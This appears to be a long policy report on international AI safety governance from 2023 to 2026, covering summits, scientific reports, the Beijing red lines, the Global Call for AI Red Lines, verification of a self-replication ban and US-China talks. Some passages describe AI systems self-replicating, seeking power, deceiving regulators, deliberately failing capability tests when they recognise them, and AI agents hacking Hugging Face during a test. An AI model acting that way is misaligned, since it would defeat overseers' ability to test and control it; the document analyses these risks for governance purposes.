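AI Safety Connect holds such side meetings at each AI summit and at the UN General Assembly, because its founder, Nicolas Miailhe, thinks annual meetings are too slow. He wants to involve more countries in managing the risks of frontier AI. The organisation held its first event in Paris in 2025. In New Delhi it arranged a day of panels and demonstrations, a closed workshop, and private talks between scientists and senior people from the industry.

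It also attracted people with official authority. Its closing panel on 20 February included ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, the head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and a vice-president of the World Bank, according to Digital Watch's record of the panel, *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). The Dutch prime minister had spoken at another session that week.

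The panellists had different priorities. Mathias Cormann of the OECD prioritised a common system for reporting AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre. Singapore's minister, Josephine Teo, said small states could not dictate rules for AI systems from elsewhere, but could test those systems and turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to aviation, where regulators set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research and simulation. Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said the greatest danger was the race between leading laboratories, and called for a slowdown.

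None of this could have altered the New Delhi declaration, because officials had settled its wording a week earlier. The declaration does not mention incident reporting. AI Safety Connect might influence later texts through the ministers it brings together, but so far only their attendance is on the public record. AI Safety Connect's sponsors include the Future of Life Institute, so a government that opposes limits on AI may not regard it as neutral.

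### Scientific reports without policy advice

The Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which may be its most durable product. Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full edition appeared shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, and Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call it the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

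The report reviews what researchers know about general-purpose AI and leaves policy choices to governments. It sorts risks into misuse, where people use AI to cause harm; malfunctions, where a system causes unintended harm; and systemic risks, such as disruption of the labour market. A diplomat can use these categories without accepting any proposal for regulation.

Some lawmakers have drawn on the report, including in California's rules on reporting AI incidents. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion in which participants said that the three categories also appear in Chinese AI law. This claim comes from anonymous speakers, and officials could have arrived at such general categories independently, but it is better evidence of influence than attendance at a summit. It also contrasts with China's behaviour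 in Paris, where MLex heard one of its envoys disparage the report.

The Singapore Consensus sets out which safety problems researchers should work on. Singapore's government convened the first meeting in April 2025, when more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on three areas of research: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from the agency that organised the meeting call the result "a common language for international collaboration".

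A second meeting in May 2026 produced an updated version that July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Staff from Concordia AI and the Future of Life Institute helped write the report and organise the work, so outsiders did much of the drafting for a government meeting. Chris Meserole, who had helped start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, sat on the steering committee.

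The new version adds a fourth area, making society more resilient, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were an estimated three to 12 months behind the best closed models, and they have safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. Casper and Mindermann therefore want research on tracing harmful models and limiting the damage they do. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as allowing an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

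Both versions of the Consensus can help governments compare results. Casper and Mindermann recommend "uplift studies", which would measure how much a model improves a would-be attacker's chances of success. In the earlier example, the novices' success rate rose from 10 to 25 per cent. American and Chinese scientists could agree on how to run that test even if their governments disagreed about whether 25 per cent was too high.

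Casper and Mindermann call for stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt existing safety methods. Although they say the Consensus is "not a policy document", a government that opposes regulation could reasonably regard that call as policy advice.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

UN members agreed in 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular discussion of AI governance. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Companies, academics and campaigners took part alongside governments.

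The co-chairs had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent more than any other type of contributor. Tanner and colleagues found that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and other resources) first, while most other groups put safety first.

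Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research organisation, are sceptical of the governments' choice. They argue that the UN assumes more access to AI must be good for poor countries and neglects who profits from it. They also think the Dialogue included too little discussion of surveillance, war and the responsibility of particular companies.

The scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. It has 40 members, and its co-chairs are Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. They declined to recommend policies because they feared politicising the evidence. The panel warned that policymakers may not get clear evidence until it is too late to act. If, as the panel estimates, the capacity of AI agents to do software tasks doubles every four to seven months, it grows about three- to eightfold in a year, so an annual report will be out of date well before the next one.

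The United States, which had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. It sent no one senior enough to make a commitment. Tanner and colleagues call this working-level participation, while Aneja and Gupta describe it as an absence.

The Dialogue cannot make rules and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Its most practical idea was a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts without creating a global regulator. Costa Rica suggested that interested countries agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as achievable because the work is mostly technical, but says it would put no binding limits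 on the United States or China.

### Who was left out in Geneva

Civil society groups, universities and UN bodies held a parallel meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) counts 180 attendees, including 70 from civil society, 24 academics, 17 from industry and 19 government representatives. Participants pressed for agreed red lines, duties on developers to keep their systems controllable, and ways for people harmed by AI to obtain a remedy.

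Participants' main complaint about official forums was that nobody could tell how submissions had affected the outcome. Some also objected to waiting for scientific consensus when human rights groups had already documented serious harms. The Dialogue's two co-chairs came to speak, which gave participants direct access to the people running the process. But the first session was over, so any effect would come in 2027 at the earliest.

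A new commission gave companies much better access. On 2 July, Rwandan President Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. They first met on the same day as the parallel gathering.

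The commission had no members from civil society or academia. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes an open letter objecting that governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a child safety researcher who signed the letter, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear when AI harms those people.

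One of the commission's aims is to build trust in AI, and the people it left out are well placed to explain why the public might lack it. The commission could reply that it will not write rules and that its task is to expand access to technology, which depends on governments and companies. Even expanding access is difficult to achieve by persuasion. The commission is modelled on a similar one for broadband, founded in 2010, and after 15 years of that commission's work, a quarter of the world's population was still offline.

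### China's alternative organisation

China has proposed a separate institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang announced it in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to develop AI together and narrow the gap between rich and poor.

The participants whom Tanner and colleagues quote noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and saw the launch as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. They also worried about competing blocs, since the United States leads Pax Silica, its own group of 24 signatories, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. An organisation with Chinese money and a permanent staff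 could still become useful to poorer countries, particularly if the UN Dialogue is not renewed after 2027.

### More states or weaker commitments?

Supporters of the broader agenda think it was unrealistic to keep the summits focused on extreme risks. eTrade for all, a UN-linked development partnership, published an article calling the Paris summit a success because it moved the debate towards innovation and the public good. Most countries have no company capable of building a frontier model, so their leaders have little reason to attend a summit about thresholds for models built elsewhere, but good reason to discuss jobs and access to computing power. The governments' answers in the UN consultation support this argument.

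The number of signatories overstates the expansion, however. The list published with the Paris statement has 57 different states, 35 of which had not themselves endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. But 21 of those 35 belong to the EU, which had endorsed it on their behalf, and New Zealand had joined in 2024. The other 13, including Mexico, South Africa, Senegal and Thailand, were new, but the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris. New Delhi was a more convincing expansion because it kept the major powers.

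Critics argue that the summits abandoned their original purpose, which TIME describes as coordinating action against threats from advanced AI. Their best evidence is that governments dropped the monitoring promise in Paris, which they could have kept while adding energy and employment to the agenda. Broad membership did not always require weak language either, since China had accepted Bletchley's warning about catastrophe.

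The early summits made fewer commitments that could be weakened than critics sometimes imply. The Bletchley Declaration did not limit any model, and the ministers at Seoul only hoped to propose thresholds. American policy also changed when Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit, and a narrower agenda would probably not have made his administration more willing to accept shared limits. But the critics are right that the commitments became weaker. Governments went from planning to define severe risks to endorsing a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "safety", and more of them signed it partly because it committed them to so little.

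## Scientists' statements and campaigns for limits on AI, 2023–2026

While governments weakened their summit commitments, scientists and campaigners asked them for much stricter limits. Senior AI researchers from China and the West met regularly to write joint statements. In September 2025 a larger campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asked governments to reach an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026. Governments had not reached one by early December 2026.

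### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four computer scientists convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. They were Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. They met at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks and to inform talks between governments.

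The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that grew out of this first meeting, now runs the series. Its co-founder Fynn Heide also helped write the guide for convenors by Guest and colleagues, which came out on the same day as the Oxford statement. The dialogues follow much of the guide's advice, but each IDAIS meeting ends with participants agreeing on a text, whereas the guide recommends joint investigation over negotiation.

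The series has also drawn people from outside academia. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and a researcher at Anthropic among the signatories of the first four statements. Fu Ying, who helped to start the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, signed three of the four. The Venice meeting was close to a mixed dialogue, because a senior official from Singapore's digital agency signed its statement.

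The scientists usually write their statement first and then present it to people with political influence. In Beijing in March 2024, they discussed research and possible regulation on the first day and agreed on red lines. On the second day, they presented these to senior Chinese officials and company executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' account, says the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice that September, former heads of state and other policy experts joined for the second half of the meeting.

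This order lets the scientists write a strict text quickly, because no government delegation has to approve it. In London in April 2026, they drafted and signed a statement in three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But it also means governments haven't said which parts they could accept, whereas they would have if the organisers had circulated a single negotiating text.

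The drafters sometimes soften their demands. The Oxford and Beijing statements called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* prints a version of the Venice statement that keeps this figure as a target for new research funds, but IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) asks only for "a significant fraction". One of the two versions is presumably an earlier draft.

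| Meeting | Main demands |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Register and audit the most capable models; shut down any system that crosses a red line |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between governments; proof of safety before release; research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Verifiable global red lines; systems that are safe by design |
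| London, April 2026 | Legally agreed thresholds for testing cyberattack abilities; defences against biological misuse |

The first four meetings were mostly about AI escaping human control. By the Shanghai meeting, the scientists no longer described this only as a future danger. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* quotes their warning that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

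The London statement focused instead on the danger of criminals and terrorists using AI. It predicted that within a year, people with very limited resources would gain some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments and developers to set thresholds above which a model must be tested and its release delayed if necessary. A "legal compact" would make these thresholds binding. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

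This narrower subject was probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, since both fear attacks by third parties. The London scientists mentioned loss of control mainly as a risk to prepare for next. A few months later, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. The attack came from a leading developer's own systems, rather than from a terrorist or criminal as in the London statement's main scenario.

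### The five Beijing red lines

The Beijing statement is the most specific of the five and the one that campaigners cite most. These are its limits, from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

| Red line | What no AI system should do, or be able to do |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" |
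| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or break the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons |
| Cyberattacks | "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| Deception | "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" whether it is likely or able to cross the other lines |

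The first red line covers both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. The limits on replication, cyberattacks and deception apply to what a system can do, so a developer could break them even if no harm occurs. The limit on power seeking applies only to what a system does.

Several words in the statement need a number or a definition before anyone could enforce them. For example, the statement does not specify how much damage counts as "serious" or how much human direction is compatible with acting "autonomously", and a regulator would have to know both to decide whether the Hugging Face attack revealed a system beyond the fourth red line.

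The scientists proposed a way to enforce the limits. Governments would register the largest training runs, and developers would have to demonstrate that their systems would stay within the limits. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets.

These statements' influence on governments is hard to trace. Ya-Qin Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used them as references when writing policy, but he is one of the convenors and does not name a policy. The overlap between the Beijing red lines and the Seoul ministers' examples is weak evidence of influence, because specialists already knew about those risks.

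The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, offers more independent evidence that international contacts changed Chinese policy. It finds that AI safety in China began as a concern of a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Senior Chinese figures then took part in the Bletchley summit and signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which made safety a legitimate subject for policy, although economic growth still came first. An internationally connected group later set up China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Carnegie's examples are a government summit and an American non-profit's statement rather than IDAIS, but some of the Chinese scientists involved also took part in IDAIS.

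The dialogues also gave scientists access to powerful officials. Around the time of the Shanghai meeting, Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, met a vice minister of science and technology and the city's Communist Party secretary, a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks he probably raised the risk of losing control of AI, but the official summaries do not list the dangers he and the officials discussed.

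### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure these were "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations initially signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. By July 2026, according to its website, more than 300 people and 90 organisations had signed. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed as a company. The political signatories are mostly former leaders and individual legislators, who cannot commit a government.

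The campaign gives examples of red lines but endorses none in particular, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Some examples restrict what people do with AI, such as delegating the launch of nuclear weapons to it or using it for mass surveillance. Others restrict the system itself. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article supporting the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that under these limits a system must refuse to cross the line even when a user tells it to. The developer therefore has to build the limit into the system and prove that it works.

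The organisers think rival governments can accept red lines because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would harm them all. They hoped a few willing countries would raise the idea in groups such as the G7, UN scientists would help define the limits, and governments would then endorse them. They chose 2026 because they expected AI to advance quickly. Their website cites an expert forecast that AI might be able to copy itself and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

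They also acted as convenors, holding six workshops in five countries over six months and engaging diplomats from more than 20. They report that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. This suggests shared concerns, but the organisers also chose whom to invite. Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons had already shown that governments can agree a subject matters and still be far from agreeing on limits.

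### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments had accepted some of the campaign's examples before it started. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour). Biden and Xi's 2024 statement covered the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither text has an enforcement mechanism. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses, including social scoring, but only within the EU.

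The campaign's website listed steps that governments might take during 2026. They took few of them:

| Step the campaign hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| The New Delhi summit endorses the first red lines | The summit took note of voluntary projects |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | The panel's first report made no policy recommendations |
| The UN Global Dialogue defines red lines in July | The co-chairs published a summary of the discussion |
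| A UN resolution or a ministers' statement opens the way to treaty talks by December | In September, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control |

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children among the recurring themes of the July meeting. Delegations from 163 countries attended, so any limits agreed there would have had unusually broad support.

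Governments moved closer to the campaign's position that autumn. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, and a warning from the UN's scientific panel that safeguards were "unravelling". In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call and promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The Oxford scientists had asked for the ability to shut down dangerous systems in 2023, and the Global Call lists it among its examples. But the scientists wanted governments to require it, and CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement.

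On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that participants urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. His request shows that no such framework existed five weeks before the campaign's deadline, and the date he set falls almost a year after that deadline.

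Governments had not produced the global limit the campaign called for, one that was both operational and enforceable. Even if every step on the campaign's website had succeeded, there would have been no such limit by its deadline, the end of 2026. The last step, in December 2026, was a resolution inviting treaty negotiations or a statement launching them, and governments can't negotiate a treaty and put it into operation by the end of the same month.

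### Could inspectors verify a ban on self-replication?

The ban on self-replication is a useful test because campaigners consider it one of the easier red lines to define. The article on the OECD's site contrasts it with power seeking, which it suggests defining as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition would cover an AI agent that installs a useful program. Self-replication is more concrete because someone can look for the copy.

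The Beijing wording still poses a difficulty because it requires human "approval and assistance". If a company's staff approve a project in which an AI system trains its own successor without further human help, they have approved the work but not assisted, so on a strict reading the system has crossed the red line. The Global Call's version requires only "explicit human authorization", which the staff have given. The two texts therefore differ on whether companies may automate AI research, which is probably the most valuable activity that either would restrict.

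Companies use software that starts extra copies of a model when more customers arrive. If an AI agent manages that software, a treaty would also have to say whether a general instruction to keep the service running counts as approval for each copy.

Negotiators could define a prohibited copy of an AI model as one that runs on a computer no authorised person has approved. An inspector who found such a copy could prove a violation, but proving that a model is unable to make one is much harder. To test for this ability, inspectors could place the model in an isolated network, give it a reason to copy itself and count how often it succeeds.

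If a model succeeds in each attempt with probability *p*, the chance that it fails all of *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 300 failures are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. But a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would also fail all 300 attempts 97 per cent of the time. If it had 100,000 similar opportunities after release, it would make about ten copies. Inspectors would need about 30,000 failures in a row to rule out that lower rate with the same confidence.

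Even that assumes the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognised the test could fail deliberately, which is why the Beijing scientists included a red line on deception. Users also search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and testers cannot try every prompt. The article on the OECD's site acknowledges that developers of current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance. The Venice statement says that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. It calls for developers to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe.

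A narrower rule could be verified now. Governments could forbid the release of any model that copies itself more than an agreed number of times in a standard test, and require companies to record every computer that runs it. The release ban is already practical. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have published a framework with red lines and early warning signs for self-replication and other risks, and a follow-up report tested 18 models against them.

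This rule would work best inside one country, where a regulator can demand access. A rival government would need to see another country's most valuable models and records. The Venice scientists suggested independent audits, software that logs how companies use a model, and monitoring devices on AI chips, mostly as subjects for research.

### Markets, legislators and former leaders

The Strategic Foresight Group, a Mumbai think tank, proposed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks in a report released in Geneva on 6 July 2026, the day the UN Dialogue opened. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* explains that countries including the United States, China, India and Brazil are adopting similar safeguards, such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and reporting incidents. The compact would turn these existing rules into minimum standards without creating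 a global regulator. The standards would address two dangers: AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes human control.

The report also argues that countries without frontier developers can influence those that have them through what it calls "demand-side governance". Such countries control large markets, government purchasing, investment and energy supplies, all of which AI companies need. The Beijing scientists made a related proposal in 2024, and Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements.

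Suppose a group of countries provides $10 billion of a developer's annual profit. If they threaten to shut it out of their markets, the developer would gain by accepting any safeguards that cost less than that. But if countries that provide three quarters of this profit decide they need the technology too much to refuse it, the developer would lose only $2.5 billion. The threat also has less effect on models that anyone can download for free, and none on systems that a company or army uses only internally. Those internal systems may be the most dangerous, because developers test their strongest models before anyone can buy them.

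ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, wants a treaty banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent anyone from building it for 20 years. Nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so the plan would also restrict earlier steps, including AI that improves other AI.

ControlAI's staff brief legislators individually and ask them to support its campaign in public. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had done so. Because their names are public, the campaign's progress is easier to check than that of a private dialogue. However, the British statement calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which is a much smaller request than a worldwide ban, so a legislator could sign it and still oppose the treaty.

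Legislators can pass national laws and press ministers to act, though they don't negotiate treaties. They can also stop a treaty after governments have agreed on it, as 34 American senators did with the Law of the Sea convention, so a convenor who ignores them until the signing may see the agreement blocked.

Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The article appeared in TIME four days before the 22 countries' declaration. Both signed the Global Call. Robinson, a member of The Elders, also signed the Venice statement. Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical weapons sites.

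These precedents suggest different kinds of agreement. Monitoring AI chips and data centres would resemble nuclear inspection, which tracks scarce materials and large facilities. Sharing information about AI incidents would be more like disease control, which depends on countries reporting outbreaks quickly. Neither solves the problem of a model that someone has already copied. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which Üzümcü used to lead, has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, but nobody can easily confirm that a government has deleted every copy of a model.

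### Objections and the campaigners' replies

Critics say the proposed limits are vague. Futurism made this criticism of the Venice statement, which described at length what governments should do but was less clear about how a disaster would happen. The Global Call is open to the same criticism because it asks governments to agree on red lines without specifying them.

The campaign's organisers reply that defining the limits is a job for scientists and diplomats, and that experts have started. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026. The article on the OECD's site suggests that negotiators first identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable cases, then use further examples to narrow the grey area. The procedure is sensible, but the campaign gained signatures partly by postponing it, because a supporter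 who mainly wants to protect children and one who wants to stop AI from improving itself can both sign the present text.

A second objection is that no major power has sponsored the campaign. The United States has been the clearest opponent. On 22 September 2026, a year after the Global Call began, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI in a speech. The campaign's website had listed Vice President Vance among the leaders who supported binding international guardrails. That listing is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech or with Vance's remarks in Paris.

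The organisers answer that the landmine and nuclear weapons bans succeeded without the largest military powers. That is true of the treaties' adoption, but frontier AI is a harder case because so many of its developers are American. Those companies' support may be more useful. The day after Trump's speech, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the UN Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models. They did not ask for a treaty with penalties, and an American company cannot sign one for its government.

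The third objection is that if campaigners set governments a deadline and governments do nothing, officials may take the next one less seriously. Guterres already faces this problem. He announced his one-year target for AI two days after the end of a conference at which governments let his 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons slip.

The organisers defend the date by saying that AI is developing quickly and that waiting would leave governments less room to act. That is a good reason for urgency, but it doesn't make a deadline believable. In 1996, when Lloyd Axworthy named a date for the landmine ban, he was a foreign minister inviting governments to a signing ceremony, where any absence would be conspicuous. The Global Call had no ceremony and no draft treaty, so governments could miss the deadline without anyone noticing which of them had caused the failure.

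## The return to official US-China talks on AI in 2026

In September 2026 American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI since the failed Geneva meeting of 2024. Their presidents then agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments convened these talks themselves, mostly through trade officials. Experts from the unofficial dialogues had published similar ideas that spring, but it is hard to show that anyone in government used them.

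### From Beijing to Washington

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The word "constructive" gave little indication of what would follow. Both governments had used it to describe their earlier talks in Geneva, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

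Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that talks on "AI protocols" would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He thought the talks could start within four to eight weeks.

On 7 September 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry still said only that the two sides were in contact about AI (邵 and 冯, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York to prepare for President Xi's visit to Washington that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) gives AI one sentence at the end, after the trade issues. The Chinese commerce ministry described the conversation as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round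 (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

Using the trade talks to discuss AI had an advantage, because Bessent and He already met regularly and were more senior than the officials who had met in Geneva in 2024. But trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so this also made it more natural to bring up American controls on chip exports.

According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. By 21 September, Bessent had told an interviewer that the two sides had agreed to open an "incident line" and that senior officials would discuss AI again in Shenzhen in about two months (凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). Xi's visit began two days later, so officials had settled the main result before the presidents met.

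### Two names for one dialogue

The White House announced the outcome in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, the last day of the visit. The Chinese government published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
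| Purpose | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government did not use it in its own text. Campaigners and researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than humans, so the American text, read literally, could exclude most existing models. Nobody in either government seems to read it that way, but it is an odd choice of term for a channel meant to prevent misunderstandings. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years on a glossary because of this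 kind of problem.

Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments apparently counted the New York talks as the first. In both, the governments promise only to "exchange views", which commits neither side to negotiate any limits.

The governments disagreed about where such an exchange should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Two days after the Chinese text came out, Guo said China still regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In October the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed something close to what Kratsios had ruled out, telling two American visitors that the countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's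 top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts might make relations more durable than friendship between two presidents would.

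### Did the November exchange take place?

The public record does not settle this. On 10 November, Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due.

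Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, mentions a separate session of the dialogue or names a delegation. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the session, or officials may have met without publicity. Either way, there is no joint text to judge the result by.

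Most of what is known about the substance of the talks comes from the American side. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails", then added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to a news aggregator's summary, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

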